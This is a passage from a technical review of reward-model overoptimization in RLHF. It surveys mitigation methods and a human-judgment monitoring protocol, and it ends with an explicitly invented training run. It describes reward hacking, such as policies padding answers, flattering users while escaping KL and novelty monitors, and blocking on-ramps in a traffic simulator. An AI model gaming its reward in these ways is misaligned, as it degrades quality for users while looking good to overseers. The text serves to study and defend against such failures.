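GRM also reduced overoptimization. Yang and colleagues trained proxies on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model and used them to select the best of up to 405 answers. With proxies based on Mistral, GRM reached an average gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for the standard proxy. With PPO, the standard proxies' gold scores began to fall early, while GRM's kept rising. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterward. The gold model was also based on Mistral, so the gold scores may not reflect some errors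 it shared with those proxies, but this would affect both the standard proxy and GRM.

The benefit varied by task. With Gemma and the full data, GRM averaged 70.8 percent on RewardBench and simple label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, averaged 70.6. On the reasoning questions, label smoothing scored 77.4 and GRM scored 65.2. Replacing GRM's nonlinear head with a linear one raised its average to 71.5.

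Yang and colleagues derive their text loss from an adversarial problem, in which the reward model minimizes

comparison loss + γ × (highest KL-penalized score any policy could get)

A reward model that gives a very high score to some odd answer does badly on the second part of the objective, because a policy could learn to write that answer. Under certain assumptions, the objective becomes a comparison loss plus text losses. GRM departs from this derivation by giving the text layer and the scalar head separate weights, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it resists such a policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, described earlier, trains an actual adversarial policy.

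### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Reward models that agree on familiar answers often disagree once a policy has moved, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with their ensembles. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, use several such models to make a single one. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained network, with different settings and the data in different orders, and average their weights:

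φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The weight-averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, while an ensemble of M models takes M times as much. Averaging weights would normally ruin a neural network, but it works here because the models share their pretraining and their weights stay close enough that interpolating between two models gives one at least as accurate as the average of the two. Ramé and colleagues make the reward models more varied by starting them from different checkpoints of the same language model.

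Averaging the weights of several training runs can suppress accidental patterns more strongly than averaging their scores. In a simplified network with two layers, a feature affects the score through a product of two weights, a × b. Suppose all ten runs learn that factual summaries are better and set both weights for that feature to 1. Averaging leaves them at 1. Suppose one run also memorizes a mislabeled comparison by setting both weights for some odd feature to 1, while the other nine leave them at 0. Averaging the scores reduces that feature's effect from 1 to 0.1, while averaging the weights makes each weight 0.1 and reduces the effect to 0.01.

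Mislabeled comparisons are common. Ramé and colleagues cite a 72.6 percent agreement rate among the people who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model. They report that weight averaging, unlike ensembling, reduces the memorization of wrong labels.

In summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by the preference oracle that served as the true reward. The control reward still rose and then fell during training, but averaging more models raised the peak and delayed the fall. This pattern would be expected if weight averaging, like an ensemble, does not remove the mistakes that all the runs share.

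### Data that break spurious cues

A spurious feature that is present throughout the data has to be removed by other means. If 80 percent of the chosen answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80 percent of the time by counting tokens, and the comparisons don't correct it. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish an answer's quality, which depends on the prompt, from artifacts such as length or bold type, which can be seen without reading the prompt. They then add comparisons in which the artifacts don't predict the winner.

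The method takes each prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and adds the four answers to two other prompts drawn at random. It labels the new pairs by simple rules:

- If one answer was written for the prompt and the other wasn't, the one written for it wins.
- If neither answer was written for the prompt, the result is a tie.

For each original comparison, this gives eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. A good answer to another prompt loses because it is off topic, even if it is long and well formatted. If lengths don't depend on the prompt, the longer answer wins half of the eight new pairs. A reward model that scores answers by their token count is then right in 53 percent of the nine pairs with a winner (the original pair and the eight new ones), compared with 80 percent of the original pairs alone.

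Training a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it this way raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Policies trained with DPO improved more, with their MT-Bench score rising from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10 and their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. A modest gain in reward model accuracy can thus accompany a large gain for the policy, probably because policy training exploits the cues that the added data weaken.

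Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that the added data eliminate the effect of artifacts. A reward model could fit every added comparison by scoring off-topic answers low and preferring the longer of two relevant ones. The method works to the extent that networks don't learn this more complicated rule, and the policy results suggest that they mostly don't.

If the developer already knows which cues cause trouble, it is possible to remove them without any retraining. *HARVE* (2026) compares the hidden states of good answers with those of answers that exploit a known weakness, and finds the directions in which they differ. It then deletes the part of the scalar head that points in those directions. For a single direction d of length 1 and head weights w, the new weights are

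w − (w · d) d

Moving an answer along d then does not change its score. Across eight reward models, the edit increased the share of targeted comparisons won by the good answer by 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the stronger of the fine-tuning methods tested. The edit would also remove useful information if quality varied along d.

Correcting for one cue may lead the policy to exploit another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirected optimization pressure. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the length-corrected win rate improved, but the policies still overoptimized, possibly more severely. Length was evidently not the only feature that training could exploit. The pairs in *RRM* have an advantage here because they weaken any cue that is visible without the prompt, including cues nobody has identified.

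### A reward based on intent

*GIFT*, a method for robots, is the closest counterpart among learned rewards to a mechanistic species model. It tries to identify why a person prefers one behavior to another. In its main example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag. An ordinary learned reward may favor packing paintbrushes specifically, even though the person cares about packing art supplies in general.

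Before deployment, the method uses a language model to compare the person's demonstrations with behavior the person didn't prefer and describe the likely intent in words. When the robot later encounters new objects, the language model identifies which ones serve that intent, replaces each with its counterpart from training, and treats the others as distractions. For example, it replaces molding clay with a paintbrush. The robot then applies its original reward to the altered description of the scene.

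The learned reward therefore only receives objects it has seen before, so it never has to extrapolate to a new one. In simulations with four tasks and more than 50 objects, these rewards more often picked the behavior people would prefer than did rewards that matched objects by appearance or by name. Matching by appearance confused a paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching by name confused it with a toothbrush. The margin over the next-best method was about 20 percent in the two more complex tasks and 7 percent in the others. A language model that matched objects without a stated intent did worse, mainly because it missed relevant objects. In two tasks on a physical robot, the method again favored the right objects.

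*GIFT* also includes an error bound. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of dissimilarity between two situations, then replacing one with the other causes an error of at most L times their dissimilarity. But the language model only answers yes or no to whether two situations match, and a yes sets their dissimilarity to 0. The bound is then 0 even if the match is wrong, so its reliability depends on the language model's judgment.

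The comparison with mechanistic models is also weakest here. A biologist can measure how much frost a leaf survives, but the stated intent is a guess from a few demonstrations. The language model may describe the intent too narrowly or too broadly, and the method cannot abstain when the intent is unclear.

### Why constraints help

A constraint could improve transfer by making the reward model's function smoother or by stopping the model from using spurious features. In the cane toad study, these two effects were the same, because smoothing the curve also removed the false drop in suitability at high temperatures.

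The spurious feature is often the simplest one available to a reward model, so a preference for simple functions can make the model rely on it more. Suppose that helpful detail, Q, and length, L, always rise together in the training data, with L = 3Q. A score aL + bQ fits the data perfectly whenever 3a + b = 1. Penalizing the size of the weights, a² + b², leads to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so 90 percent of the score comes from length. A policy that adds three units of padding and no detail then gains 0.9 points, compared with 1 point for adding a unit of detail and the three units of length that usually accompany it. Making the function smoother cannot help because it is already linear. Small models and tight KL limits have also been found to increase reliance on length, which may have a similar cause.

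These methods support both explanations to different degrees. *RRM* changes only the data and leaves the network as flexible as before, so its gains are hard to attribute to smoothness. The same is true of *HARVE*, which removes particular directions. Weight averaging is closer to smoothing, since it suppresses what individual runs memorized but keeps any cue they share. GRM could work either way, because keeping the hidden state usable for text generation may both reduce memorization and preserve features that are more informative than length.

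The length test described earlier could help settle the question for GRM. A developer would score padded and more detailed versions of the same answers with both a standard reward model and GRM. If GRM relies less on length, it should score the detailed answers further above the padded ones than the standard model does, even at lengths common in the training data. If it only makes the function smoother, its two curves of score against length should have fewer irregular bends, while the gap between them should stay about the same.

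## Deciding what to do as the policy moves away

During training, a developer needs a way to notice when the reward model is becoming unreliable, and a plan for what to do next.

### What to settle before training

The developer should settle four things before the first training step:

1. The reference set. This should be the answers that annotators judged to train the reward model. The starting policy's answers can replace them only if the judged answers came from that policy.
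2. The novelty score. One reasonable choice is the dissimilarity index in a small latent space, together with a range check on a few named properties such as length.
3. The threshold. It should come from tests that leave out whole policies, as for the area of applicability. If 5 percent of the answers in those tests exceed the threshold, then 5 percent is a normal share during training and 30 percent is not.
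4. The error limit, meaning the lowest accuracy at which training may continue. Suppose the reward model ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly on held-out policies, and the developer sets the limit at 65 percent.

No theory determines the error limit. Setting it early helps, because a bad result is tempting to explain away once the reward curve is rising. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends treating thresholds and normalization as part of the reward function and recording them with each version of the reward model.

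### Why people have to judge new answers

At each checkpoint, the developer logs the KL divergence from the starting policy, the share of answers beyond the novelty threshold, and the average proxy reward. The same survey suggests also tracking the distribution of scores and collecting answers with unusually high reward but little independent support.

These numbers are very easy to compute, but none of them measures whether the answers are good. The proxy reward rises in both good and bad runs. KL divergence doesn't show which direction the policy has moved in, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone at very little KL. For example, if a policy raises the share of its answers that flatter the user from 2 percent to 15 percent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 0.18. A novelty score won't help either if the annotators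 saw plenty of flattering answers.

Only new judgments of the current policy's answers can show whether the reward model's scores still track quality. Developers often collect these judgments too late. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes runs in which the loss and reward curves look healthy, nobody collects human preferences during training, and the decline in quality becomes apparent only after deployment.

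Software errors, rather than a flawed reward model, can make the training reward rise while held-out quality falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, lists examples. One is formatting prompts differently in training and evaluation. Another is including text returned by tools in the loss, which teaches the policy to repeat that text. These errors are worth ruling out before building a new reward model.

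### How many judgments it takes

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in pairwise accuracy from p₀ = 75 percent to p₁ = 65 percent. If accuracy is still 75 percent, the chance of a false alarm should be 5 percent. If it has fallen to 65 percent, the chance of an alarm should be 80 percent. The standard method, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* explains in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one. For a one-sided test it gives

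n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The normal distribution has 5 percent of its probability above 1.645 and 80 percent below 0.842. With the two accuracies filled in,

n = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.477) / 0.10]² ≈ 124

The alarm goes off if the reward model correctly ranks 85 (69 percent) or fewer of the 124 pairs. Stricter requirements quickly increase the number of pairs needed.

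| Requirement | Comparisons per check |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 75% to 65% | 124 |
| The same, but check ten times with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 230 |
| The same as the first, but with the 75% estimated from a sample of equal size | 259 in each sample |
| Detect a fall from 75% to 70% | 482 |

The sample should be random, with each pair from a different prompt. If annotators judge only novel answers, they can't find mistakes on familiar ones. When the share of novel answers rises, the developer can add a second sample of 124 pairs drawn only from novel answers.

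If nearly all of the current policy's answers have the same fault, accuracy on those answers barely tests how the reward model judges that fault, because few pairs contain one answer with it and one without. Annotators should therefore also compare the current policy's answers with those from the last checkpoint the developer accepted.

### Continuing, discarding scores or penalizing novelty

If accuracy has held up, the developer can continue, even if many answers are novel. Ecologists have found that models moved to a new area can do very well or fail completely. In *Modeling the Distribution of Geodia Sponges and Sponge Grounds*, a model for one sponge species reached an AUC of 0.962 in a part of the northwest Atlantic where it had not been trained. A model for the whole genus, fitted in the same place but moved to a different part, did no better than chance. Records from the new areas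 showed which model had transferred. The risk of continuing is that 124 comparisons will often miss a smaller decline.

A more cautious option is to discard the scores of novel answers. Ecologists call this truncation. The *extra_truncate* function in flexsdm, a software package for species distribution models, replaces predictions beyond a novelty threshold with zero by default, or can mark them as missing. Zero is a sensible guess for habitat but has no fixed meaning as a reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports average scores of about −7 to −9 from its gold-standard reward model. On that scale, a score of zero would give novel answers a much higher reward than average.

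Marking a novel answer's score as missing is safer. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 9, and only the last one is novel. Some training methods reward each answer by how far its score lies above the group's average, which is 3.75 here, so training would make all three familiar answers less likely. Without the fourth answer, the average is 2, and the answer that scored 3 becomes more likely. However, the policy then learns nothing from the novel answer, even if it was excellent. The policy can also drift further into unfamiliar answers without any score to correct it.

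A novelty penalty, as in InfoRM and the caution method, avoids the sharp boundary by subtracting more from the score the more unusual the answer is. But the developer has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and it lowers the scores of good new answers too. It also doesn't correct errors on familiar answers, which may explain the result of the Pessimism's Paradox experiment.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

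A developer can instead limit how much the policy changes as a whole. The usual limit is a KL penalty, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different measure. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the behavior of a base policy, which is normally the policy that training starts from. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward is lower than the base policy's, so a policy whose true reward has peaked and fallen, but is still above the base policy's, is not hacking.

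One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which the policy controls a few of the cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

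true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of new to old probability over the trained policy's answers, minus 1. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is larger than the square root.

Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL when a policy makes extremely rare answers more common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy raised the share of badly overrated answers from one in a billion to one in a hundred. That change has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

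The guarantee only covers small policy changes, though. The earlier reward model, whose independent normal errors gave it 75 percent accuracy, has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, a proxy gain of g standard deviations corresponds to a KL divergence of g²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of e^(g²) − 1. The bound therefore falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 0.6, even though the true reward never declines in that example. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the bound reaches zero at about 1.4.

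In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on chatbots, penalizing the policy for moving away from the base policy mattered far more than which penalty they used. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 9.16 with neither, while the base policy had 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. They picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

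The choice of measure made a larger difference where actions have lasting effects. In a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetic patients, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Limiting the change in doses gave a true reward of about −75,000, slightly worse than the base policy's −73,000. Limiting the change in the situations patients ended up in gave −48,000. The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot writing a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

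Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the idea further. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. If g is the proxy gain, the worst possible true gain is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This bound is tighter than the first, but both become positive at exactly the same point, so it doesn't extend the range in which improvement is certain. It is useful in training, where it improved worst-case results in the paper's experiments.

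Both methods need a value for r, which nobody knows without true-reward data, and neither bound covers behavior that the base policy never shows. The original method also allowed more of this behavior than it should have. It uses a second network to estimate how unusual each action is, and Liu, Sun and Zheng found that this network was undertrained.

### Reweighting the old judgments

A developer who can't afford new judgments may be able to make better use of the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model during the run, giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the current policy.

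A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the version that fits best on the starting policy's answers, but a different version may fit best on the current policy's answers. More data from the starting policy doesn't close this gap. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the right value even with unlimited data.

In the earlier length example, true quality was L − L²/12, with L in hundreds of words, and the reward model was a straight line. If answer lengths are spread evenly around an average of m hundred words, the least-squares line has a slope of 1 − m/6. The slope is 0.5 at an average of 300 words and −0.5 at an average of 900. Even a million judgments of answers around 300 words would therefore produce a reward model that favors longer answers, which is wrong for answers around 900 words.

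To correct for this, the method multiplies the loss on each comparison by an importance weight:

w = [π(chosen|x) · π(rejected|x)] / [π₀(chosen|x) · π₀(rejected|x)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the judged answers. If π is three times as likely as π₀ to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weighted average of the old losses then estimates the loss on the current policy's answers.

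In principle the reward model would need retraining after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues did it in stages:

1. Train the policy on 100,000 answers with the current reward model.
2. Calculate new weights and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons.
3. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one.
4. Reset the critic and continue training.

Shorter stages gave worse results, possibly because the critic needs thousands of answers to adjust to a new reward model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

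The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer, in percent.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

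Only the first row averages several runs. The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may not account for most of them. In a separate test with one run per setting, ordinary training won 59.6 percent of comparisons and the full three-stage method won 71.7 percent. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the KL reference won 67.5 percent, a gain about two-thirds as large as the full method's.

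The weights used in practice also varied little. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. No comparison can then have a weight above 1.0023, and one with a raw weight as low as e^(−100) still gets about 0.90.

Without such flattening, the effective amount of data would shrink quickly as the policy moves away. Suppose the policy's answers are normally distributed along one feature and their average shifts by d standard deviations. Then n weighted comparisons are equivalent to about n·e^(−2d²) unweighted ones. For example, 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 1,350 unweighted ones at a shift of 1 (a KL divergence of 0.5), and to about three at a shift of 2 (a KL divergence of 2).

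Weighting also can't supply judgments that nobody made. If no annotator saw an answer longer than 500 words, no set of weights will show what people think of a 900-word answer. The weights still exist in this case, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability.

### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, another way to keep up with the policy without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's last hidden states for each answer along with the answer's text. A small attention module combines the two, and the hidden states gain influence as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring layer, which adds little computation.

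Each retraining step needs pairs with a winner and a loser. For each prompt, R2M labels the answer that currently scores highest as the winner and the one that scores lowest as the loser. A second term in the loss pushes the scores within each group of answers further apart.

R2M raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to 34.5 percent, from 28.4 percent with ordinary training. On summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4 percent, so the states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a standard preference test also rose, from 72.3 percent to between 77 and 79 percent.

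The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they don't show how accurate the reward model was on the policy's new answers. A bigger concern is that R2M's labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model scores a padded answer highest, R2M labels that answer the winner and trains on it. The method may sharpen judgments that are roughly right, but it has no outside evidence to correct a confident mistake, so a developer who uses it still needs the fresh judgments.

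### Stopping, or collecting new labels

Stopping training is the simplest response to a failed check, and the developer should usually also return to an earlier checkpoint. Stopping prevents further damage but gives up any improvement that a better reward model could have produced. The peak formulas can't give an exact stopping point, because estimating their coefficients takes the same kind of judgments.

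To go further, the developer has to collect judgments of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how best to do this over four rounds. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a small reward model on the labels, and then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model with a very weak KL penalty.

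Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold scores, though both were much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even there. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

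The policy's starting point also mattered, and returning to the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had often learned bad behavior that the new reward model couldn't undo, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights worked better but didn't fix the worst cases. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, damaged policies were hard to recover, which is a good reason to check early.

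### An invented run

The following run is invented, but its numbers follow from the rules above. The reward model was 75 percent accurate on held-out policies before the run, and about 5 percent of the answers in that test exceeded the novelty threshold. At each checkpoint, annotators compare 124 random pairs of the policy's answers. They also compare 124 new answers with answers from the last accepted checkpoint. The developer investigates if the reward model ranks 85 or fewer of the random pairs correctly, or if annotators prefer fewer than half of the new answers. Proxy reward is measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

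| Checkpoint | KL | Novel answers | Proxy reward | Pairs ranked correctly | New answer preferred | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6% | 1.2 | 94 of 124 | 79 of 124 | Continue |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7% | 2.0 | 79 of 124 | 69 of 124 | Go back to 1, relabel, retrain |
| 3 | 4.0 | 31% | 2.1 | 91 of 124 | 76 of 124 | Judge novel answers, then continue |
| 4 | 9.0 | 52% | 3.4 | 80 of 124 | 50 of 124 | Stop and keep 3 |

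At checkpoint 2, the policy has begun to flatter users, and the novelty score fails to detect it. The annotators had judged many friendly answers, so the flattering ones score as familiar. KL and the proxy reward don't show the problem either, but the random sample of fresh judgments does. About 15 percent of answers now flatter the user, so a quarter of random pairs contain one flattering answer and one plain one. The reward model always scores the flattering answer higher, while annotators prefer the plain one 70 percent of the time. The reward model's accuracy is therefore 30 percent on those pairs and still 75 percent on the rest, or about 64 percent overall.

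The comparison with checkpoint 1 doesn't reveal this yet, because most of the new answers are plain and somewhat better than before. If the developer had waited until 95 percent of answers flattered the user, few pairs would be mixed and accuracy would recover to about 71 percent, above the alarm level. The comparison would then reveal the problem, because annotators would clearly prefer the older, plainer answers.

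The developer reads the misranked pairs, notices the flattery, and collects 2,000 new comparisons that include it. The developer then retrains the reward model on the old and new data together, updates the reference set and threshold, and resumes from checkpoint 1.

Checkpoint 3 raises a false alarm. The policy has started adding worked examples, a format that hardly appears in the training data, and the share of novel answers jumps to 31 percent. Accuracy on the random sample is normal, but most of those pairs involve familiar answers, so the developer orders another 124 comparisons in which both answers are novel. The reward model ranks 92 of them correctly, and training continues. Truncation would have discarded nearly a third of the scores, and a novelty penalty would have discouraged a format that people like.

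At checkpoint 4, the proxy reward is the highest so far, but the reward model fails the accuracy test and annotators prefer the older answers. The developer could relabel again, but decides that the likely gain isn't worth the cost. The checks used 1,116 comparisons in total, fewer than the single round of relabeling used.
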